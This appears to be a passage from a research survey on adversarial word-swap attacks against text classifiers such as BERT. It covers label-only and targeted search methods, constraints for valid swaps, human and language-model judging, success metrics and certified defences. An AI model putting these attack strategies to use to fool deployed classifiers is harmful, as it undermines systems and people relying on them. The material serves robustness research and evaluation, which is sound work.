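| Particle swarm | Probabilities | 141 | 446 |
| Genetic algorithm | Probabilities | 196 | 376 |
| GADe | Top label | 243 | 1,801 |
| HydraText | Top label | 481 | 2,681 |

PWWS runs the model almost the same number of times for both goals, probably because it goes through its ranking once and then stops, so a harder goal leads to more failures rather than more runs. For the other methods that use probabilities, adding a target multiplies the number of runs by between 1.7 and 3.2. When only the top label is available, it multiplies the number by 5.6 for HydraText and 7.4 for GADe. The targets in this test were demanding, since an entailment always had to become a contradiction and vice versa. But every method had the same targets, so their difficulty can't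 explain why the label-only searches had the largest increases.

### Search with the top label only

An attacker who sees only the top label can't tell almost any of the candidate swaps apart. Most label-only attacks therefore start from a text that already achieves the attack's goal. *HQA-Attack* (2024) replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. It then puts original words back and looks for closer synonyms, as long as the attack still succeeds. GADe starts the same way, then uses a genetic algorithm to make the text more similar to the original.

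In a targeted search, the starting text must already have the target label, so a random text with any other wrong label is useless. Liu and colleagues note that GADe fails if its random start doesn't produce a text with that label. If $q$ is the chance that a random changed text has a label other than the reference label, and there are $K$ labels, that chance is divided among $K-1$ wrong labels. The average target therefore has a chance of $q/(K-1)$. With ten labels, this is one ninth of the untargeted chance, and some targets will be much less likely than average.

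In the running example, the model labels none of the changed headlines Sci/Tech. An attacker who wants that label could make 1,000 random picks and learn nothing about which swaps to prefer.

The target also makes the second stage harder. Suppose the search starts with all three swaps, which make the model predict Sports. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can restore "contest" and then "capital", leaving only swap A, because the model predicts Business after each step. An attacker who wants Sports can restore only "Leaders", which leaves two swaps.

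Some methods learn from the model's labels during the search. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes texts that already fool the model and estimates each word's importance from the label changes that swaps cause. This makes sense because such texts can lie close to the border between labels, where a single swap may change the label and so show that the word matters. But the attacker has to reach that border first, and a targeted attack has to reach the border of the target label.

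*LimeAttack* (2023) objects that a poor starting point limits both the success rate and the quality of the result, and searches from the unchanged text instead. HydraText also starts from the unchanged text. Its label-only version scores texts that have not yet succeeded higher if they have more swaps, because Liu and colleagues observed that texts with more changed words tend to be closer to fooling the model. It also keeps texts with fewer swaps, so in practice it tries random substitutions until one works. The number of swaps is a reasonable guide to how far a text has moved from its original label, but a weak guide to which label it is moving toward. In the running example, swaps A and C together give Sports a probability of 0.068, while swap B alone gives it 0.286.

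### Label-only methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mainly tried to reduce the number of queries. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still begins with random synonyms but replaces the greedy second stage with a form of random sampling. At each step, it proposes a new synonym at one of the positions where the starting text differs from the original. It accepts or rejects the proposal based on the text's quality and how often changes at that position have flipped the label before, and it queries the model only about accepted proposals. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to any of these positions later.

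Against BERT on AG's News, with 100 queries per text, LBA changed 14% of the words, while four older label-only methods changed between 25% and 39%. All five methods had the same 78% success rate, as expected, because they shared the same random start and then only had to keep the wrong label it had found. In this design, the later search affects the quality of the text but not whether the attack succeeds. Improving that search would therefore do little for an attacker who can't find a text with the target label.

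*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction from changing. To test a set, it leaves those words in place, masks others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. A bandit algorithm divides the queries among the candidate sets by choosing where the next query will be most informative. In the review line "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping both "great" and "character" was enough to secure the label, though keeping "great" alone was not. The attacker then replaces those words with close synonyms.

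Words that are enough to keep a label may not be the only ones that can keep it, so changing them may not change the label. Liang and colleagues rely on the observation that changing them often makes the prediction collapse. These words are less helpful in a targeted attack, because an attacker who knows which words keep the headline labeled World still doesn't know that swapping in "match" would change the label to Sports.

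Both 2026 papers define success as any change of label. Their query budgets are also small, at 100 in the main PivotAttack comparison and between 50 and 1,000 for LBA, depending on text length. GADe's targeted attacks on short sentence pairs averaged 1,801 queries. Unless targeted search now needs far fewer queries, it would often exhaust budgets like these before finding a starting point.

Another way to avoid the problem is to attack a substitute model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, collect the labels that the model under test gives to 50 texts, group the texts and labels into clusters by meaning, and train a small model to predict the cluster. They run a targeted attack on the small model, using the cluster furthest in meaning from each text as the target. They then send the changed text to the model under test in a single query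 and count any change of label as a success. The highest success rate with one query was 51%.

Here the attacker aims for a target label only as a way to get any wrong label from the other model. A distant target is normally a poor choice for this, since the nearest wrong label takes fewer swaps. But searching on the small model uses no queries, and Wang and colleagues expect a text pushed far from its original meaning to be more likely to fool the other model too. An attacker could use the same approach to aim for a particular label, but would need a substitute that kept the labels apart, because one trained on clusters can't separate two labels that fall into the same cluster.

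## Which swaps are allowed, and when a swap changes the right answer

The easiest way to change a model's prediction is to change the meaning of the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example "this was a good movie". Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label from positive to negative, so the model's prediction should change too. A swap exposes an error only if it is valid, meaning that people still give the changed text its original correct label.

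Edits to single characters rarely change the right answer because readers can usually guess the intended word. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 600 news texts, half of them with altered characters that fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unchanged texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. A word swap removes the original word entirely, so the attacker needs rules about which swaps to allow.

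### The four kinds of constraint

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort these rules into four kinds and illustrate each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it | Usual automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text keeps its meaning | "summer's" → "winter's" | Similarity of word or sentence embeddings |
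| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" → "compares" | Part-of-speech match, grammar checker |
| Overlap | Few characters or words change | "summer's" → "5umm3r's" | Edit distance, limit on the share of words changed |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | "Shall I" → "Am I gonna" | Classifier trained to spot altered text |

Not every attacker needs all four. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone sharing a pirated PDF can alter it openly, since the people who download it know and don't mind.

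Meaning is the hardest of the four to check automatically. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A minimum of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, 0.9 allows up to about 26 degrees, and 0.98 allows up to about 11 degrees.

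Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to synonyms, because antonyms also occur in similar contexts. Yang and colleagues note that in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly". Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Language models that fill in a blank have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues give the example of "the food was", after which "good" and "bad" are equally fluent.

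A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, so it can take some context into account. But its similarity scores may depend more on how many words changed than on which ones. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) reports that the share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity scores for classification tasks and 97% for sentence pairs. The paper treats this as a sign that both measures are useful, but it is also a reason for caution, because changing "good" to "bad" in a 200-word review alters only 0.5% of the words.

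### What two early attacks allowed

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's word swaps on a convolutional network that labels film-review sentences from the SST dataset as positive or negative. The old and new words had to be the same part of speech and have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The attack couldn't change stopwords or replace a word with another form of itself.

With one or two swaps, the attack fooled the model on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. In one very negative review, replacing "nice" with "wonderful" was enough. The error is convincing because a slightly warmer word would hardly change a reader's verdict on the film. The model may still be vulnerable to valid swaps in the other 98% of sentences, because strict rules also exclude many valid swaps.

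TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' greedy attack, allows more swaps. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. (Morris and colleagues give the minimum as 0.5.) It keeps neighbours with the same part of speech as the original word, then uses a sentence encoder to reject swaps that change the text too much.

The description of this last check is inconsistent. The prose describes comparing each candidate with the original text, but the pseudocode compares it with the already modified text. An attack that followed the pseudocode could end up far from the original through small changes that each passed the check.

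Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers per task to judge 100 attacked film reviews and 100 attacked sentence pairs from SNLI. The judges' labels for the original and changed versions agreed 92% of the time for reviews and 85% for sentence pairs. On a similarity scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), the changed reviews scored 0.91 and the changed sentence pairs scored 0.86.

Jin and colleagues also report a case where a reasonable swap changes the right answer. "A kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running", but swapping "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the kid may be a boy. The same swap would probably not change the correct label of a film review, so whether a swap is valid depends on the task as well as the words.

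### What happened when the rules became stricter

Morris and colleagues doubted that asking people about "similarity" was a good test, because two sentences that differ by one word can look similar and still mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4 (agree).

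TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, a 2018 attack that uses a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's changes turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. People distinguished real reviews from TextFooler's altered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

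The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method with stricter rules. They used human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added LanguageTool to reject swaps that introduced grammatical errors. The average meaning ratings rose to 4.06 on long film reviews (IMDB), 4.18 on short ones (MR) and 3.94 on business reviews (Yelp), with only the Yelp rating just below the threshold. Readers' accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8%.

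The attack success rate against BERT also fell (first two rows below). The other rows show the results after Morris and colleagues removed one strict rule and kept the rest. MNLI, like SNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs.

| Rules | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| All strict rules (TFAdjusted) | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
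| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without the sentence rule | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the word rule | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word rule blocked the most attacks. On IMDB, removing it raised the attack success rate above TextFooler's original rate, even with the 0.98 minimum for sentences still in place. Changing a few words probably makes little difference to the vector for a review of more than 200 words. The grammar checker blocked few attacks by itself, perhaps because words similar enough to pass the other rules rarely break the grammar.

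Some errors remained under the strict rules. Changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's prediction on a short review that tells readers to skip the movie. But Morris and colleagues conclude that the models were fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time once the swaps had to preserve meaning and grammar. Most of the attacks' earlier success had depended on looser rules.

Looser rules also affected comparisons between search methods. TextFooler allowed less similar words than GeneticAttack, which it had appeared to beat. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TFAdjusted's stricter rules on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of texts and the greedy search on 10.6%. Under TextFooler's rules, the rates were 95.0% and 91.1%. The genetic search therefore succeeded slightly more often, but under the strict rules it ran the model an average of 4,432 times per text, compared with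 27 for the greedy search.

The same problem can arise when comparing targeted and untargeted attacks. If the targeted version also has a looser similarity threshold or more substitutes to choose from, the difference in success is weak evidence about the effect of the goal.

### How often people keep the original label

Preserving a text's meaning and preserving its correct label are different requirements. Swapping "good" for "terrific" in a review makes the praise stronger, but both words support a positive label. The 2022 paper *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* treats the requirements separately, asking its 60 volunteers one question about meaning and another about sentiment.

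Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested validity with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of original texts and 71.86% of attacked ones. Since they mislabelled about 11% of the originals, the difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm from the attacks than the full 28.14% error rate on attacked texts.

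Participants chose the correct label for 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly below their rate on the original texts, but for only 55.4% of those altered by BAE and CLARE, close to the 50% expected from guessing. BAE and CLARE both use language models to propose replacements, and a word can fit a sentence while reversing its sentiment.

This is compatible with the poor meaning ratings that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler, because a review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly favourable or unfavourable. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's texts scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

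Participants suspected 60.33% of the attacked texts of being computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. They also thought the attacks had introduced grammatical errors in 40.6% of texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Text that passes a grammar checker may therefore still seem ungrammatical to readers.

A striking example can mislead readers about how often an attack fails. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacked texts, shows the IGA attack replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which reverses the sentiment. But IGA had the highest rate of correct labels of the nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues, at 87.5%.

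There is less evidence for tasks with more than two labels. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), three volunteers labeled 200 attacked texts from AG's News and 200 from MNLI. Their labels were correct for 77% of the AG's News texts and 84% of the MNLI texts. The AG's News result is less worrying given that crowd workers in a study by Ebrahimi and colleagues correctly labeled only 87.49% of unchanged AG's News texts, although the two studies used different people and texts.

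Comparisons of how often the original label is still correct after an attack are rough. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that the field has no standard way to measure this, and that instructions, datasets and the strictness of the judges all affect the result. In the paper's small test on financial news, the original label was still correct for 59% of texts from its paraphrasing attack and 50% from a competing attack.

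*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" attack success rate by counting only the successes that people accept. For example, if an attack fools the model on 80% of texts and people accept three quarters of those changes, the real rate is 60%.

### Language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some recent work uses a language model instead. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label texts altered by LBA and four older label-only attacks. For LBA, GPT-4o's label matched the original correct label on 66.20% of texts from MR, 87.43% from AG's News, 94.67% from Yelp and 91.88% from IMDB. On the unchanged texts, GPT-4o was right between 89.4% and 98.4% of the time.

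Guo and colleagues also had ten volunteers label 50 attacked texts per method from each of MR and IMDB. For LBA, the volunteers chose the correct label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. Across all five methods and both datasets, the human and GPT-4o figures differed by at most 4.2 percentage points.

This is encouraging, but GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different sets of texts. GPT-4o judged texts from attacks with the smallest query budget, while the volunteers judged texts from attacks with a larger budget, which generally change fewer words. The comparison also covers only averages, so GPT-4o could match the human average and still disagree with people about many individual texts.

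A more basic problem is that the language model used as a judge can be fooled by the same swaps as the model under test. The judge will then give the wrong label to a valid text, and the researcher will count a real error as a change of meaning. Guo and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o itself changed its label on 71.68% of MR texts and 50.74% of Yelp texts. They give the attacked model's full name as that of a "mini" version, so the judge may have been harder to fool. Some of the new labels may also have been reasonable because the swaps had changed the text's meaning.

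In the extreme case, the judge and the model under test are the same model with the same prompt. Every successful attack then makes the judge disagree with the correct label, so the measured validity is zero even if none of the swaps changed the right answer. A judge from a different model family should reduce this problem, but measuring the reduction requires human labels for a sample of the same texts.

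The judge can also label a text correctly when the text reads badly. On AG's News, GPT-4o gave the correct label to 87.43% of LBA's texts but rated only 15.51% of them as fully understood. A few topic words can be enough to classify a news story even when the rest is garbled.

### Whether a target makes invalid swaps more likely

If the model has learned its task reasonably well, the words that most raise the target label's score will often be typical of texts with that label, and people rely on many of the same words to choose a label. A targeted attack may therefore change the correct label more often than an untargeted one, though there are reasons to doubt this hypothesis.

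Swaps B and C show how this could happen. Together they make the running example read like a sports headline, but each looks harmless by itself, since a match is a kind of contest and a capital is a city. A rule that checks one pair of words at a time can't detect the change of topic, because the new reading comes from the whole headline.

Swap A, the untargeted choice, is not clearly safer. "Executives clash in contest for the capital" sounds like a business story, partly because "capital" can also mean money. The two goals differ in degree. An untargeted attack can succeed by reaching whichever other label is closest or by replacing specific words with vaguer ones, while an attacker who wants a distant label usually has to add evidence for it.

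In BU-SPO, Yang and colleagues swap in names from the target class, which can change the correct label. Suppose a World story mentions a minister and the target is Sports. If the most frequent person in the Sports texts is a footballer, the attack can replace the minister's name with the footballer's. The new name isn't a synonym, and a few more swaps could turn the text into a sports story, making Sports the correct label.

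Even so, a new name doesn't always change the topic. Yang and colleagues give the example of a Business story about the pay of chief executives whose firms sent jobs overseas. Replacing "New York" with "Empire State" made the model predict Sci/Tech, although the story was still about business. The model had apparently learned to rely on a place name that had little to do with the topic. Both targeted and untargeted searches can exploit such errors.

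If the constraints on swaps are strict enough to preserve the correct label, a targeted attack that needs typical Sports words will fail more often, but its successes will still be valid. Any difference in validity between targeted and untargeted attacks should therefore be largest under loose constraints. The version of BU-SPO with a semantic filter picks the successful text most similar to the original but sets no minimum similarity, so it returns a text even if every successful one has changed the topic.

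No published human study appears to have compared targeted and untargeted attacks under the same constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only sentiment tasks with two labels, where both kinds of attack have the same goal. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* uses tasks with more labels but reports no comparison with a targeted attack. *T3* (2019) is closer, because it had 533 crowd workers perform the tasks on both original texts and texts from a targeted attack. But it had no untargeted version for comparison, so its results can't show the effect of adding a target.

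To test this directly, researchers could take texts from a task with at least three labels and run a targeted and an untargeted attack on each, with the same substitutes and constraints. People who didn't know which attack had produced a text would then label the results, along with the originals. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, about 250 texts per type of attack would be enough to detect a fall in validity from 85% to 75%. The researchers would also have to allow for the number of swaps, since targeted attacks often need more. The number of swaps may matter less than it seems, though, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and validity.

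### Which constraints to drop when the aim is explanation

Some attacks drop most constraints. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that takes candidates from counter-fitted embeddings but doesn't require a minimum similarity or a matching part of speech. On MR, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%, while BAE reduced it to 36.49%. GAversary changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE.

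Singh and colleagues recommend the attack for security tests in which faithfulness to the original text matters less. Using it to count errors is risky, because the accuracy figure is valid only if every changed text keeps its original label. All the attacks they tested replaced proper nouns, for instance swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities. Such a swap would rarely change the topic of a news story, but it could easily change the right answer for a model that checks facts.

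Explaining a prediction is a different task that doesn't need all four constraints. Non-suspicion is the easiest to drop, since the researcher isn't trying to deceive a reader. A limit on the number of swaps should stay, because it is hard to tell which words mattered when half of them have changed. Grammar is worth keeping in a looser form, because if a text is badly garbled, the model may be reacting to the garbling and not to the new word.

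Whether a swap must preserve meaning depends on the claim. Someone who claims that the model made an error has to show that the correct label stayed the same. Someone who asks which words would make the model predict Sports should allow "match", even if readers would then choose Sports too. The swap would still show that the model treats "match" as evidence for Sports, whether or not the prediction is right. Counterfactual edits, which are small changes that produce a specified different prediction, are also allowed to change the correct label.

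An untargeted test measures how sensitive the model is to wording if every swap preserves the meaning. If some swaps change the meaning, it also measures sensitivity to content, which any good classifier should have.

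## How success and sensitivity are measured

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which a search finds a permitted change that meets the goal. Researchers often attack only the texts that the model labels correctly, but some attack every text in a sample, and this choice can greatly change the rate.

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an untargeted attack turns 600 of those predictions into errors. The success rate is 75% of the correctly labelled texts but only 60% of all texts. It becomes 80% if the researcher also counts the 200 original errors as successes. Accuracy after attack is the share of texts that the model still gets right, which here is 20%. If $a$ is the accuracy on unchanged texts (clean accuracy) and $s$ is the success rate on correctly labelled texts, then

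$$\text{accuracy after attack} = a(1 - s) = 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$$

A low accuracy after attack can come from a sensitive model or from one that was often wrong to begin with. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) separate these two causes in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* The error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change. They cite an image classifier that was 87% accurate on unchanged images and 46% accurate under attack. Of its 54 percentage points of error under attack, 13 were already there before the attack.

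Two papers on word swaps show how the choice of which texts are counted can affect which method looks better. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) trained classifiers to react less to small changes in the embeddings, and attacked 1,000 randomly sampled texts per dataset. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) extended the method but attacked only texts that the model had labelled correctly, then compared their results with the 2025 figures. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics, the new convolutional network was 90.7% accurate under a particle swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for the older one.

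But the new network was only 63.3% accurate on unchanged texts. An attacker can always leave a text unchanged, so accuracy after attack can't exceed clean accuracy when both are measured on the same texts. As a share of all texts, the new result is about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57.4%. If the 2025 sample included texts that the model got wrong, as random sampling suggests, the older method did better. The same conversion reverses the ranking in all twelve comparisons between the two methods, although the smallest difference is less than one point.

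*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, listing the accuracy of ordinary models as 0% under all five attacks tested. Every text in that test had already fooled the ordinary model, so no other result was possible.

### What each success costs

A success rate also depends on how many words the attacker may change and how often the attacker may run the model. For the headline, a limit of one swap allows an untargeted success but prevents a Sports success. A limit on queries can have the same effect. An attacker who tries A, B and C alone and then in pairs reaches the untargeted goal on the first run and the Sports goal on the sixth, so Sports would look unreachable with a limit of five runs. Constraints can matter even more, as shown by the fall in TextFooler's success rate under stricter rules.

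The modification rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. For the headline, it is 14% for swap A and 29% for B and C together. An average over several texts can be either the mean of their rates or the share of all their words that the attack changed. If an attack changes 2 of 10 words in one text and 10 of 200 in another, the first average is 12.5% and the second is 5.7%.

The query count is the number of times the attack runs the model. Failed searches often use the whole query budget, so including them can raise the average. If 60 successful searches take 50 runs each and 40 failed ones take 500 each, the average is 50 over the successes and 230 over all 100 searches.

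The similarity score is usually the cosine similarity between sentence-encoder vectors for the original and changed texts. When Yang and colleagues altered a story about chief executives' pay, they kept the version with "Empire State" because it scored 0.9877, while one with "AFP" scored 0.9724.

Average similarity scores are hard to compare across datasets. Zhang and colleagues asked an early 2023 version of ChatGPT whether texts altered by TextFooler were similar in meaning to the originals. On AG's News, the average cosine similarity was 0.92, and ChatGPT labeled 58% of the altered texts as similar. On Amazon product reviews, the average was only 0.81, but ChatGPT labeled 78% as similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small changes are harder to detect in longer texts.

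Averaging only over successful attacks can also make a harder goal seem to need fewer word changes. Suppose a targeted search for the label Sports succeeds only on headlines that need one swap, while an untargeted search also succeeds on difficult headlines by changing three words. The targeted search will then have the lower modification rate. A fairer comparison uses only the texts on which both searches succeeded.

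### What a targeted rate must add

A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen. A researcher can pick a wrong label at random, use the second most probable label, use the least probable one, or try every wrong label in turn. The least probable label isn't always the hardest to reach, as the Sci/Tech example showed.

Suppose a researcher runs an untargeted search on 100 World headlines, and then one search for each of the other three labels. The constraints and the budget per search stay the same. The results are invented:

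| Result | Headlines out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Untargeted search succeeded | 60 |
| Business reached | 45 |
| Sci/Tech reached | 30 |
| Sports reached | 10 |
| At least one target reached | 62 |
| All three targets reached | 6 |

The targeted searches succeeded in 85 of 300 attempts, an average success rate of 28.3% across targets. Drawing one target at random for each headline would give the same expected rate, but the draw alone would add a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

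Carlini and Wagner's other two cases use each headline's easiest and hardest target. An attack succeeds on the easiest target if any of the three searches does, a rate of 62%, and on the hardest only if all three do, a rate of 6%. "Easiest" could also mean the label that is easiest across the whole set, which is Business, at 45%. The same experiment could therefore be reported as 6%, 28.3%, 45% or 62% targeted success.

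It also helps to record which labels the untargeted search produced. Suppose 42 of its 60 successes ended at Business, 15 at Sci/Tech and 3 at Sports. Choosing Business as the target raised that label's count only from 42 to 45, while choosing Sports raised its count from 3 to 10. The Sports search is therefore better evidence that the attacker can steer the model to a chosen label, even though its success rate is lower.

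### Why searching for every label can find more

The targeted searches succeeded on 62 headlines and the untargeted search on only 60. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a perfect untargeted search would have succeeded on at least 62. This search missed at least two of those headlines, and more if it succeeded on any where all three targeted searches failed. The best estimate of the number of vulnerable headlines counts each one on which any of the four searches succeeded.

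The three targeted searches also had three times the budget, so a fair comparison would give the untargeted search two more attempts from different starting points. Experiments on images suggest that this wouldn't always close the gap. Uesato and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR10 images to resist attack, then attacked it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the image within a permitted distance of the original. The classifier was 61.1% accurate under the untargeted version and 56.3% accurate under MultiTargeted, an attack that runs a separate search for each class and keeps the best result.

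The two versions try to lower different quantities. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $r$ for the correct class, they are

$$z_r - \max_{k \neq r} z_k \quad \text{(untargeted)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_r - z_t \quad \text{(for target } t\text{)}$$

The untargeted search tries to close the gap between the correct class and whichever wrong class scores highest at each step. It can use up its steps approaching a class it never reaches, even when it could have reached one that was further away. A search for a fixed class avoids this problem. But each search in MultiTargeted only has to raise its class above the correct one, and a third class may score higher than both. The 56.3% is therefore a better untargeted measurement, but it doesn't give a success rate for any particular target.

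MultiTargeted used 20 random starts of 200 steps for each of nine wrong classes, or 36,000 steps in total, compared with 4,000 for the untargeted attack. The extra steps can't be the whole explanation, because when Uesato and colleagues gave the untargeted attack 100,000 steps (1,000 starts of 100), it did slightly worse than with 20 starts of 200.

The stronger test, MultiTargeted, also almost eliminated one defence's advantage over another. One of the classifiers that Uesato and colleagues trained was 59.41% accurate against a simple 20-step attack, compared with 57.11% for TRADES, an earlier method. Against MultiTargeted, the figures were 52.64% and 52.58%.

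Researchers studying word swaps don't appear to have adopted this practice widely. In their 2026 papers on label-only attacks, Guo and colleagues and Liang and colleagues count any change of label as a success, and Liu and colleagues gave each sentence pair a single target. The practice gains nothing on two-label tasks such as film reviews. It would take three searches per text on AG's News and nine on Yahoo! Answers. The benefit should be greatest for greedy searches and small budgets, and would disappear if the attacker could try every permitted text.

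### Measuring a shift when the label stays the same

Success rates don't count swaps that shift the probabilities without changing the top label. The distance $D$ defined earlier, usually called total variation distance, measures these shifts too. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, so it is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none before.

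The total doesn't show which labels gained or lost probability. Swap A, which changes the label, moves 0.272 away from World, and 0.211 of that goes to Business. Swap B, which doesn't change the label, moves 0.257 from the other three labels to Sports. A study of one target label should therefore also report the change in that label's probability.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

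$$\text{KL} = \sum_k p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

Uesato and colleagues use the divergence in training to make a classifier's predictions more stable. It needs no correct labels, since it only compares the model's predictions before and after the change, so they could apply it to unlabelled images. The divergence is 0.160 for swap A and 0.238 for swap B, which reverses the order given by total variation. This is because the divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities, and swap B multiplies the probability of Sports by ten. Which swap a model is more sensitive to may therefore depend on the measure.

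The label can change only if the total variation is large enough. A shift of size $D$ can lower the probability of World by at most $D$ and raise that of another label by at most $D$, so it narrows the gap between them by at most $2D$. World leads Business by 0.288, so no change with a total variation below 0.144 can alter the prediction. A larger shift may or may not alter it. Swap C has a total variation of 0.157 and leaves the label at World.

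### Certificates: proving that no permitted swap succeeds

A failed attack leaves open the possibility that a better search would succeed. A certificate closes it for a given text by proving that no permitted combination of swaps meets the attacker's goal. An untargeted certificate must show that the reference label stays ahead of every other label:

$$z_r(x') > z_k(x') \quad \text{for every } k \neq r \text{ and every permitted } x'$$

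Showing that $z_r(x') > z_t(x')$ for every permitted $x'$ is enough to rule out target $t$, and this requires a positive margin over only one label. Any other label that always beats the target also rules it out. All three swaps together lower the headline's World logit to 0.2, below Sci/Tech at 0.4, but the Business logit never falls below 1.3, so Sci/Tech can't win. The headline therefore has a targeted certificate against Sci/Tech but can't have an untargeted one, because swap A succeeds.

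With realistic numbers of swaps, a researcher can't check every version of a text and has to calculate bounds instead. Interval bound propagation does this by carrying the lowest and highest possible value for each number through the layers of the network. The resulting ranges include every value the swaps can produce, but they can be too wide. Suppose the attacker may make only one swap. The World logit can fall to 1.0 with swap A, and the Sports logit can rise to 1.5 with swap B. With separate intervals, Sports appears able to overtake World, although no single swap produces both values. Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists.

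Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. The true worst-case accuracy is at least this figure and at most the accuracy after attack. These bounds hold only if both figures refer to the same model, texts and permitted swaps.

**Random smoothing.** Text-CRS, the method by Zhang and colleagues, makes many noisy copies of a text's embeddings, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the embeddings can't overturn the vote. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is safe as long as the total embedding change is smaller than

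$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For synonym swaps, Zhang and colleagues use a different noise distribution, which makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones, but they still compare the winner with the runner-up.

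Ruling out one target can be much easier than ruling out every wrong label. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of a headline are classified as World, 30% as Business, 8% as Sci/Tech and 2% as Sports. The untargeted certificate covers changes up to 0.39σ. Replacing the runner-up, Business, with Sports in the formula rules out Sports for changes up to 1.15σ, nearly three times as large.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Text-CRS with BERT reached a certified accuracy of 92.8% against synonym swaps on AG's News at the lowest noise level. An ordinary BERT model was 93.68% accurate on unchanged texts. The certified figure comes from 500 texts, so a difference of less than one point is within sampling error. More noise makes it possible to certify larger changes but generally lowers accuracy. On IMDB, certified accuracy fell from 89.6% at the lowest noise level to 78.8% at the highest. At any one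 noise level, certified accuracy declines as the permitted change grows, then drops suddenly to zero.

These certificates are also based on random samples, 100,000 per text, so each holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. They apply only to the smoothed classifier and don't show how the original model responds to word swaps.

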